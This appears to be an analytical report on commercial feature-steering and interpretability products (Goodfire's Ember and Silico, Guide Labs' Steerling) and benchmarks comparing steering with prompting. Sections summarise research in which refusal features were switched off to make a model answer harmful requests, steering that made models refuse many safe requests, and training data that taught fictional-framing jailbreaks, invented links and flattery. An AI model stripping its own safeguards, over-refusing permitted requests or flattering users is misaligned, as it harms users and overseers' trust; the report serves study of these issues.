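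The same mechanism could be used to fetch documents only when the model needed them. Many companies look up relevant documents for every question and add them to the prompt, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which makes each request longer and slower. Ember could instead halt the answer when a feature linked to a need for that information became active. The customer's software then caught the interruption, looked up the documents, added them to the prompt and asked the model to continue from where it had stopped. Goodfire's example again used an advertising deal with Coca-Cola. The weakness is that the feature may become active only after the model has begun to answer without the documents, and the model then continues from that beginning.

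These examples need a feature that is active at the right moments, not precise control over what the model says. Labels describe when a feature is active, so the examples avoid the gap between a feature's label and the effect of steering it. A developer could get a similar result by running a separate classifier on the user's question, though it would not track the model's answer as it is generated.

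### Prices and rate limits

Goodfire charged by the token, at the same rate for input and output. Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* lists the closed beta rates, and Contrary Research reported the later ones in 2025. For comparison, *Exploration Tier Details* (2025) lists what Cerebras, which runs AI models on its own chips, charged for the same two models without steering.

| Price per million tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
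|---|---|---|
| Ember, closed beta | $0.18 | $0.88 |
| Ember, 2025 | $0.35 | $1.90 |
| Cerebras, August 2025, input | $0.10 | $0.85 |
| Cerebras, August 2025, output | $0.10 | $1.20 |

Suppose each of the hotel's requests has 1,000 tokens of prompt and 200 tokens of answer. A thousand such requests cost $2.28 on Ember's larger model and $1.09 at Cerebras. If steering halved the answers, the Ember bill would fall only to $2.09, because most of the tokens are in the prompt. At Cerebras, an instruction to answer in two sentences would add less than a cent per thousand requests. The savings from shorter answers therefore would not cover Ember's higher price, and a customer would choose steering for brevity only if it produced better answers than the instruction did. These sums are small for a single hotel, and an engineer's time to find and test the features would cost far more.

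The rate limits mattered more for a large business. Contrary Research reported that each organization was capped at 50,000 tokens per minute across all its use of the API, enough for about 41 of the hotel's requests. A customer running at the cap all day on the larger model would use 72 million tokens and pay about $137. Cerebras allowed 300,000 tokens per minute even on its exploration tier. Meta's own API allowed 250,000 per minute on the 70B model, according to *Rate limits*, but only ten requests per minute. Unless Goodfire raised the cap for particular customers, Ember suited experiments and small deployments, and no customer could have paid more than about $50,000 a year in token fees.

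Auto Steer and AutoConditional were limited to 30 requests per minute, compared with 1,000 for search and reranking. Contrary Research took this as a sign that the automatic tools cost much more to run, which fits how Auto Steer works, since it has to write examples and try out values. At that rate, a busy service could not work out new edits for each user's message, so in practice a customer would run Auto Steer once while setting up an assistant, then save and reuse the result.

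### The open release and the withdrawal

Goodfire published the SAEs behind Ember on January 10, 2025, as it had promised at launch. Anyone could then download the dictionaries for both models, and engineers with the hardware to run a Llama model could steer it without paying Goodfire. The company removed toxic features before the release and, on its model pages, directed people who wanted the feature labels to Ember. Without those labels, an engineer had tens of thousands of numbered directions and no description of what they meant. Goodfire continued to sell the labels, the search tools and model hosting.

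The hosted service lasted a little over a year. Goodfire's posts on steering now carry a note, dated February 2026, that the company's "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." The note doesn't give the exact day or a reason. In the same month, Goodfire announced a new round of funding and published an essay, *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*. Its later work focused more on shaping models during training.

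Customers who had saved their variants as files kept a record of each edit's feature label, strength and position in the SAE. If the published dictionary uses the same numbering, they could rebuild those edits on their own machines. The 70B dictionary is also still available on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features. Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains how visitors can steer models that the site runs itself by searching for a feature and setting its strength with a slider, much as in Goodfire's preview.

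Hosted steering remained available after Ember left the market. *Steering*, from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a version that needs no dictionary of features. The customer supplies positive and negative examples of a style, and the software computes a steering vector from them. This avoids having to train and label an SAE for each new model, but the customer gets no list of features to inspect, search or use as a condition.

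## How well feature steering controls a model compared with prompts and fine-tuning

To be worth buying, a steering product has to control a model better than a written instruction does, or do something an instruction can't. Most research teams that have compared the two since late 2024 found that steering worked less well than prompting, and several found that it made models worse at unrelated tasks. Later work has narrowed the gap, and steering has beaten prompting on a few tasks. Nearly all the tests used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

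### Anthropic's first measurements

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet that the company's first paper had only illustrated. The study covers 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20, then tested the steered model's general ability and its behavior. The ability tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. The behavior tests were BBQ, a set of questions designed to bring out stereotypes, and opinion questions on abortion and immigration.

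For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well at settings between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that one range fit every feature. If the scale is the same as in their first paper, the setting of 10 that made Claude describe itself as a bridge was well outside that range.

Between −5 and 5, steering often worked as the feature labels suggested. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from the bottom of that range to the top increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideology reduced them by 47%. A feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the overall BBQ bias score by only about 3%, but it lowered age bias by 17% and didn't reduce the model's accuracy on BBQ.

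The same edits changed answers on other subjects. Raising the feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the immigration feature. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to activate on text about immigration, so a customer who read its label and examples would have had no warning of this effect.

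Prompts can have side effects too. In a small extra experiment on the abortion and immigration questions, Anthropic found that prompts were about as sensitive and as specific as steering. The tests were limited to multiple-choice questions, with only ten answers drawn for each. The edit applied to the user's question as well as the model's answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question. The company concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes.

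### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same tasks. The researchers took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 examples that contained it, and the researchers paired these with 72 that did not. They then tested how well each method could make the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 include the concept in answers to ordinary requests.

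Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it addressed the request (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a model that writes fluently about the bridge and ignores the request scores zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths per concept, picked the one that scored best on five requests and tested it on five others.

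The benchmark also tested how well each method could detect whether a passage contained the concept. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it.

| Method | What it does | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Adds an instruction written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
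| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.676 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Steering vector | Subtracts the average activations of two sets of examples | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | Uses the feature whose label names the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The full fine-tuning score covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model. The others are averages over two layers in each model, so they don't show how results differed between the models. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, while SAE steering scored about 0.16 on both. Larger models follow instructions better, so prompting may have an even greater advantage on the models businesses use today.

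The design favored SAEs because every concept came from the SAE's own dictionary, whereas a customer such as a hotel may find that no feature matches what it wants. But it put them at a disadvantage by relying on automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to these labels. The task was also narrower than most commercial uses, since it involved inserting a topic rather than making answers warmer or shorter.

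### A test of Goodfire's Auto Steer

AxBench did not include Goodfire's tools. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) directly tests one of them, Auto Steer, the Ember feature that turned a short phrase into a set of edits. It compares Auto Steer with prompts on 14 requested behaviors and 171 MMLU questions, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Auto Steer changed behavior more than the prompts did, with average ratings of 3.33 against 2.98 on the smaller model and 3.57 against 3.10 on the larger. But MMLU accuracy dropped from 66% to 46% on the smaller model and from 87% to 73% on the larger. The sample of questions is small, but the drops are too large to be explained by chance. A customer could have turned the strengths down by hand, though this would probably have weakened the effect. This is the closest thing to an independent test of a commercial steering product,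 and it supports Goodfire's claim of strong control, but it also shows a loss of accuracy that the company's examples mostly left out.

### Labels describe when a feature is active

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied the gap between a feature's label and its effect by distinguishing input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which push the model toward particular words. One input feature in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary." Turning it up moderately did not produce text about that word, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school," as if continuing the phrase "primary school." An output feature for hair, at the right strength, produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

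The team devised a test for output features that takes little compute. They first worked out which words a feature's direction favors, by applying the calculation that the model uses to turn its last activation into word probabilities. They then turned the feature up strongly while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and checked whether those words had become likely. Few features scored high as both input and output features. Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Ember edited its Llama models about 60% of the way through, between these two ranges, although the ranges may be different in Llama.

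Dropping features that failed this test raised the AxBench score on the 9-billion-parameter model from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but their unfiltered features already scored well above the 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark, so part of the improvement came from other differences in their setup. The filter also discards concepts whose features fail, so it doesn't help a customer who wants one of them.

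Better labels brought steering closer to fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled features with the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange put on their posts. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the best matches, tuned the strength for each feature, and reached scores close to LoRA's on several of the site's forums, though prompts still scored higher. They noted that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions, and described steering as "*controlled* damage" that is less useful in production than in research.

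Picking SAE features from examples instead of labels did not improve steering in AxBench. Choosing whichever feature best separated the positive and negative examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Ember's contrastive search also looked for features that separate two sets of examples, so it may have been better at finding features that detect a concept than features that steer the model toward it.

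### One concept can be spread over many features

An SAE's training rewards it for using few features at a time, which can lead it to split a broad concept into several narrow features. A formal tone might become separate features for legal prose, business letters and academic writing. A customer who turns up one of them gets only part of the concept.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank features by how differently they behave on two sets of examples and then steer with the top 100 or more. Adding features helped at first, but beyond some point results leveled off or got worse. They then kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original top 100, so the ranking was leaving out useful features.

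One study tried to improve steering by combining the highest-ranked features with others whose directions are close to them, giving less weight to the more distant ones. This often raised success rates on tasks such as making text less toxic by about one percentage point, and by at most 4.5, with almost no change in fluency. The study did not test prompts. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration on an open-weight model, found that combining features did not make control more robust and that prompting still worked better.

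A larger dictionary may make feature splitting worse. In the SAEs that He and colleagues trained for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a dictionary of 65,000 features recovered the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000 for one type of activation. They suspect that the extra features broke up stable concepts, or that narrow features replaced broader ones in some cases. If so, a customer who turned up the feature for a broad concept could miss the cases covered by a narrower one.

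### Strengths that break fluency

With every steering method in AxBench, the model followed the user's request less well as steering strength increased. At extreme strength, a hair feature made the model write "hair" over and over.

Morise tried to design an edit that changes the model's behavior while keeping its text fluent. The method ignores labels and looks only at how often each SAE feature is active. Let p be the share of target examples on which a feature is active, and q the share for the text the model is starting from. The gap between them, for that feature, is

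j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

The gap is 0 when the two rates are equal and 1 when the feature is always active on one set and never on the other. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, it is about 0.15. The sum of the gaps over all features measures how far the text is from the target. The method uses the SAE's weights to estimate how a push in any direction would change every feature's rate. It then adds features to the push one at a time, choosing whichever would reduce this sum the most and rejecting any that would move the text too far from a general sample.

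Morise tested this by having a model ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as a question about causes or alternatives. The table shows the share of Gemma 2 9B's questions that a judge model assigned to the intended type, counting only settings where the average score for fluency and format was at least 4.9 out of 5.

| Type of question | Steering, layer 31 | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
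| Criteria | 80% | 98% |
| Causes | 100% | 94% |
| Scope | 93% | 26% |
| Consequences | 96% | 100% |
| Implementation | 100% | 75% |
| Evidence | 100% | 91% |
| Alternatives | 94% | 91% |

Steering beat prompts on five of the seven question types, one of its best results against them. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed, and on questions about causes the prompt reached 86% and steering 44%. Morise reported steering's best result over a range of strengths, and a customer who put as much effort into wording the prompt could probably improve on its 26% for questions about scope. Steering also took at least 10,000 example questions of each type to prepare.

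### Comparing a feature with a steering vector

A customer who wants to steer a model can use SAE features or a plain steering vector, which costs much less to make. The evidence on which works better is conflicting. Vectors beat single SAE features in AxBench, but the sets of features that Liu and colleagues tested mostly beat vectors in five of six combinations of model and task.

The two methods are hard to compare partly because their strengths have no common scale. A weak edit can look more precise than a strong one because it hardly changes the model and so preserves its abilities. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matched the two edits by size, defined as the change in an activation relative to the activation's own length. The researchers tried to get Gemma 2 9B to answer requests it would normally refuse, and counted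 an answer only if it was coherent and a judge model rated it unsafe. When they switched off 3,200 features, only 31% of the answers were coherent. A person checked 30 incoherent answers that the judge model had rated unsafe and found all 30 meaningless.

Comparisons of the methods usually edit SAE features at one layer but add the steering vector at every layer. When the total size of the change was equal, the SAE edit succeeded 7 to 10 percentage points more often. This does not establish that sparse features are more efficient, because the SAE's change was concentrated in one layer while the vector's was spread over 42. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the vector applied only at the SAE's layer.

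| Size of the edit | SAE features | Steering vector at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% |

The vector now did better at every size. It also did better at the two larger sizes when the researchers limited it to directions the chosen SAE features could produce, so the SAE's directions were not the main problem.

The reversal has been shown only in this one model. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, SAE features did much better than a vector spread across all layers, but the team did not run the same-layer comparison on those models. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE edits lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 44 to 50 points, so results from very small models may not carry over to larger ones. Customers can learn little from a vendor's chart showing features ahead of vectors unless both edits were the same size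 and acted at the same layer.

### What turning up refusal costs

Goodfire said its jailbreak defense did not affect a model's performance. O'Brien and colleagues measured how Phi-3 Mini changes when refusal is always turned up. They asked the model how to make a firebomb and noted which SAE features were active as it declined, which gave them fewer than 100 candidates. They then clamped candidates on a sample of 250 requests and kept the feature that increased refusals most consistently.

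The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to consider safety before answering.

| | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Attack success rate over several turns | 56% | 29% | 43% | 33% |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
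| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 22% | 55% | 36% | 46% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

Steering made the model much more likely to refuse harmful requests. It also made the model refuse many safe ones, though the system prompt caused more of these refusals on XSTest, whose safe questions contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. More surprisingly, steering reduced the model's general ability. The steered model got more exam questions wrong, though it did not refuse any, and on MMLU it tended to choose answer C.

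Turning up a feature for Western philosophy instead of refusal lowered some scores even further, and the model said that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%.

How much steering damages a model's other abilities does seem to depend on how the edit is made. Luo and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 9B to refuse harmful requests, 91% of which it had answered without steering. Bringing that rate below 30% with a steering vector lowered the model's score by 3 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while turning up SAE features lowered it by 19 and 6. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports the opposite ranking on four models and thirteen kinds of jailbreak. Its method compares the model's activations on the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak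 text, and shifts only the features that differ reliably. Choosing features this way may do less damage than turning up whatever is active during a refusal, but no published test has compared the two directly.

None of these experiments disproves Goodfire's claim, which was about an edit that is usually off. If a detector wrongly triggers on a share r of harmless questions, average accuracy on those questions is

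(1 − r) × unsteered accuracy + r × steered accuracy

Based on the MMLU figures for the higher clamp, a false-alarm rate of 1% would lower the score by about a third of a point, and a rate of 10% would lower it by about 3.3 points. Goodfire's claim would therefore be nearly true at 1% but not at 10%.

### Where steering still has an advantage

Customers can set the strength of steering with a number, but in a prompt they can only use words such as "slightly" or "very." Phi-3 Mini refused more often with each increase in the clamp value.

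Steering can also beat prompting on tasks where instructions work poorly. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built eight steering vectors to reduce bias about characteristics such as age, gender and race, and tuned each one on part of the BBQ benchmark. The vectors outperformed prompting in every comparison. They improved results by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third. Much of the benefit therefore depended on testing with data similar to the tuning data. Customers who can collect good examples of their own problem could expect more from this approach than those who rely on a ready-made vector.

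For most customers, steering is only slightly faster than prompting. A two-sentence instruction adds almost nothing to the time a model needs. A style guide of several pages adds more, and a model steered through its activations doesn't have to read one. But when Morise applied an edit at a single token, little of its effect remained in the model's internal state at the next token, so the server has to keep repeating the edit.

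Activations are more clearly useful for detecting concepts than for steering a model. In AxBench, the plain steering vector steered the model poorly but had the highest detection score, 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 for asking a language model whether the concept was present. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the test passages were fairly easy. Detection from activations is still practical for anyone who runs the model, because the model already computes them when it answers, whereas asking a language model takes another request. ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, scored 0.938 and 0.543 respectively. It needed only 144 examples per concept and no SAE.

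## Products that build control into the model or its training

Customers of a steering API edit a model that someone else trained, using labels written after training, and those labels often fail to predict what an edit will do. Two companies have tried to avoid this problem by acting earlier. Guide Labs trains a language model from the start to make its predictions from named concepts. After withdrawing Ember, Goodfire began selling Silico, software that helps customers trace a behavior to its cause and then change the model or its training data.

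### A model trained on named concepts

Guide Labs released the weights of its model, Steerling-8B, on February 23, 2026. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that SAEs are used to search for controllable concepts in a model that may never have had them, so reliable control requires designing the model for it.

This kind of training needs labeled text. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained a model that labeled each passage in more than a trillion tokens of text with the concepts it contains.

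Steerling computes an activation h for each token, as other transformers do. A concept layer then splits the final activation into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for the 33,000 named concepts, u is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 more concepts that the model learns during training without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The model is trained to predict text as usual, but it is also penalized when its named concepts don't match the labels, when u doesn't account for what k leaves out, and when k and u carry the same information.

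The last step of a language model scores each possible token by multiplying the activation by a fixed list of weights for that token. Because the activation is a sum of parts, one for each concept, the score is also a sum, and each concept's contribution to it can be calculated exactly. If "whale" scores 5 and the marine life concept contributes 2 of that, removing the concept at this step leaves 3.

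The equation has the same form as the SAE's, and it would hold for any set of concepts, because ε is defined as the remainder. The important question is how much the model relies on ε. Guide Labs randomly removed parts of ε during training to teach the model to do without it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that, on text the model had not seen, over 84% of the contributions to token scores came through concepts, and that dropping ε had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 84% includes the discovered concepts, which come without labels, so the share from named concepts is lower.

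A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts driving its decisions. The exact arithmetic partly answers this, since whatever the concept layer contributes to a score does affect the output, but it does not guarantee that a concept means what its label says. The earlier layers can learn to pack extra information into a concept's weight, which is called concept leakage. To limit leakage, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's concept weights with the correct labels during training, though less often as training went on. The model detects its named concepts well on new text, but as with SAE labels, a customer would still have to test the edits.

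### What a Clarity user adjusts

On June 3, 2026, Guide Labs opened an invitation-only research preview of Clarity, a chat platform that runs a version of Steerling tuned to follow instructions. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) describe it as an ordinary chatbot with a steering button. The user clicks the button, searches for a concept, chooses to amplify or suppress it, and can compare the steered answer with the original side by side. In their example, a question about African fauna produced an answer about land animals. They searched for "marine," amplified a concept called "Marine Sea Life," and got an answer about fish.

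Amplifying a concept in Steerling adds the concept's direction to the activations at every layer from a chosen point onward. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of blanks and fills them in any order. The edit applies to every blank still to be filled, so the concept can appear wherever it fits in the block.

With Ember, customers had to find a workable strength for each feature by trial and error. Guide Labs calculates the strength instead:

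strength = τ / (the largest increase in any token's score from one unit of the direction)

The target τ is the same for all concepts. With τ = 10, a concept whose direction raises the score of its top token by 2 per unit gets a strength of 5, and one that raises it by 0.5 gets a strength of 20. This puts concepts on a common scale at the last step. But the edit first passes through many layers, which may affect each concept differently, so choosing a strength probably still takes some trial and error.

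Suppression is harder than it looks. Subtracting a concept's direction lowers the scores of the tokens that go with it, but raises the scores of any tokens that point the opposite way. When Guide Labs subtracted a publishing concept, it lowered words like "ISBN" and "Penguin" and also promoted "problem" and "breakpoints," which have nothing to do with publishing. The company's fix combines a push away from the concept in the earlier layers with a one-sided change to the final scores. If a is the amount that the concept's direction adds to a token's score and s is the suppression strength, then

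new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

Tokens with a positive a lose points, and the rest keep their scores.

Plant and Guo concede that rewording a prompt can often do what amplification does. They present suppression as the better reason to steer because it can work even when a prompt is designed to produce the unwanted output. In their example, a chatbot's description of a computer scientist assumed the person was a man. Suppressing a concept named "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, and they concluded that one could be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. One rewritten description is weak evidence for that. The suppressed concept concerns words for people's roles, not gender, so the edit could also affect how the model writes about jobs. A model can also write neutral descriptions and still rank male candidates higher.

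Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using the same tools to repair a model. An engineer looks up which concepts contributed to a harmful answer and which training documents resemble it, then suppresses those concepts while the model runs.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. The share was about 89% in a test model with 10 million parameters, and Guide Labs expects it to fall below 1% in the largest models, because the rest of the model grows much faster than the list of concepts.

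To measure the effect on quality, the company trained small models with and without the layer at several computing budgets. It reports that the layer shifted the exponents that relate a model's size and error to computing power by a small, fixed amount, and concludes that the cost of interpretability doesn't grow with scale. The conclusion is slightly too strong. If error follows a power law,

error = a × Cᵖ

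where C is computing power, then changing the exponent p by δ makes the ratio between the two models' errors change in proportion to Cᵟ. With δ = 0.005, a thousandfold increase in computing would widen or narrow the gap by about 3.5%. That is small, but it isn't constant.

At full size, Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023. This comparison is less controlled because the models also differ in training data and design, so it can't show whether the concept layer lowered Steerling's scores. Guide Labs made all these measurements itself.

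For a buyer, the bigger drawback is the limited choice of model. Adding the layer to Claude or Kimi K2 would not provide the same guarantees, because the guarantees depend on training with labeled concepts from the start. A customer who wants them has to use an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which is far weaker than the models other vendors sell.

### Wisent and Tilde

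Other startups worked with existing models. Contrary Research describes Wisent, founded in 2025, as selling a lightweight API built on contrastive examples, which are also used to make steering vectors. Customers can tune it on a small dataset and put it into production in minutes, but they learn less about the model than they would from a dictionary of features. Plain steering vectors scored poorly in AxBench, which suggests that fast setup doesn't ensure good control. Wisent had raised only £250,000 to £500,000 by August 2025.

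Tilde, founded in 2024 with $8 million from Khosla Ventures, released Sieve one week before Goodfire opened Ember. Sieve was a pipeline that covered the whole process of applying SAEs for fine-grained control. Tilde later moved toward infrastructure, such as systems for collecting activations, that lowers the cost of training interpretability tools.

### Silico and its research agent

Goodfire launched Silico on April 30, 2026, for companies that train or fine-tune models. The hotel with a booking assistant would have little use for Silico unless it trained its own model. Customers receive experimental results and, if things go well, a better model, rather than the steered answers that Ember provided. Verdantix, a research firm, describes Silico as available in a macOS download for individual researchers and an enterprise version that runs on a customer's own infrastructure.

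The product is built around an AI agent. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the user gives the agent a research goal, and it plans experiments, runs them across several machines, monitors them and returns results the user can inspect. It can train probes and SAEs, test whether a part of the model causes a behavior, and trace behavior to training data. Goodfire also advertises a "health check," which looks for faults such as undertraining before they hurt a model's performance.

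Balsam told Cognitive Revolution that Silico began as an internal tool and that Goodfire's researchers wrote its agent's instructions by hand to give it better judgment about which experiments to run. He wants users to feel like a professor with a hundred graduate students. Balsam said that agents can be brilliant but miss a detail that invalidates the whole result, so Silico lets users open the code behind each finding to check it.

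He also said that the platform offers only OpenAI and Anthropic models. He almost certainly meant the models that power the agent, since he described Goodfire staff using Silico to train safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Users can have Claude run their experiments but can't edit Claude's internals.

### Neuron-level edits and the launch examples

Silico lets users edit individual neurons. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number, a, and adds that multiple of a fixed direction w to the residual stream. Changing its value to a′ gives

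h′ = h + (a′ − a)w

This is clamping along the neuron's own direction instead of a feature's, and it needs no SAE. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In November 2026 two groups argued that this was a mistake. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that neurons are active on few tokens and that people can describe them briefly and predict their behavior.

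Support from outside Goodfire came from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from a fellowship program at Anthropic. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John." Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which limits what a customer can fix by changing one.

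At the launch, Goodfire showed a neuron in Qwen 3, Alibaba's open-weight model, tied to the trolley problem. This is the thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The effect of steering such a neuron is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the model starts treating ordinary choices as moral dilemmas. The same was true of the bridge feature. Most behaviors that companies want to change are less distinctive, so customers can't infer much about them from success with a trolley neuron.

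Another example concerned a well-known mistake, in which a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and verse 9:11 of a book of the Bible comes after 9:9, so a model can learn that ordering and wrongly apply it to arithmetic. An engineer who finds neurons for software versions active on a math question has a plausible explanation for the error. Switching them off permanently could fix the arithmetic but damage answers about software, so it would often be better to add training examples that teach the model to tell the settings apart. Silico is meant to help with that kind of change, which an engineer with only a steering API couldn't make.

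In the third example, a test about disclosure, boosting neurons tied to transparency flipped a model's answer nine times out of ten. If Goodfire ran ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The count also measures only whether the answer flipped, not whether the model's reasoning stayed sound or whether the edit would make the model disclose things it should keep private, such as a customer's records. The natural comparison would be an instruction to favor disclosure.

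Balsam later described an error that Goodfire traced to a single neuron. In the test question, everyone in a group has had eight drinks except one person, who has had four, and the model has to decide whether that person should drive. Models reliably choose the four-drink driver. The neuron's value rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning it up corrected the answer and, according to Balsam, had no off-target effects. He would still prefer a model in which the neuron had the right value from the start.

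Balsam also offered an explanation for the narrow range of usable strengths in Ember. Models often arrange related concepts along curves, such as the days of the week around a circle. A steering vector from Monday to Friday cuts straight across that circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, its halfway point is only about 22% of the way from the center to the edge, in a region that corresponds to no day and is unlike anything that arose in training. Goodfire now tries to push activations along the curve, which Balsam said works far better. This requires finding the curve first, which is more work than subtracting two averages.

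Goodfire says its tools take AI training "from alchemy to precision engineering." Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected that Silico adds "precision to the alchemy." The launch examples mostly support Bereska's view. An engineer can calculate how a heavier beam will affect a bridge before building it, whereas Goodfire located neurons, changed them and observed the results. Its work on training data is closer to engineering, because there Goodfire makes predictions in advance.

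### Predicting what training data will teach

Companies usually refine a language model with preference data, meaning pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely and the other less likely. But the better answers may share other traits, such as length or flattery, and the model learns those too.

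Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, describes a way to find such lessons before training. Goodfire runs the dataset through the model, records which concepts the model computes for each example, and uses them to predict what training will move the model toward or away from. The method relies on Balsam's view that this late stage of training mostly makes existing behaviors more likely and adds little new knowledge. If that is right, the concepts the model computes for an example are good evidence of what the example will reinforce.

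Goodfire tested the method mainly on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, using models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. It reports that the forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much behaviors changed (R² = 0.9). The method also identifies the training examples responsible for each predicted change, so an engineer can delete them or adjust the training so the model doesn't learn the behavior from them. These fixes worked less consistently than the forecasts.

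| What the data taught | Behavior after ordinary training | After Goodfire's fix |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional setting excuses harmful requests | Answered more harmful requests | Refused again, with similar gains in general ability |
| Helpful answers contain links | Gave many more links on sensitive topics, nearly all invented | Invented links only partly reduced |
| Flattery suits nonsensical questions about physics | Praised the user's ideas | Not fully removed |
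| Goblins, which Goodfire planted as a test | Mentioned goblins in about half of answers | Goblins removed |

The search also found a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. In each pair, the answer marked as better wrote the scene and the other declined, so the trained model readily wrote such scenes. Hardly anyone would think to test for that, which is the best argument for searching the data itself. A careful reader could have spotted the problem in a single pair, but not easily among 260,000.

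The goblin test is the most convincing of the four because Goodfire knew the right answer, but a planted quirk is probably easier to isolate than flattery that occurs only in odd conversations about physics. Balsam also said that deleting examples and adjusting the training signal worked about equally well and caused about the same off-target damage. Goodfire is building both methods into Silico.

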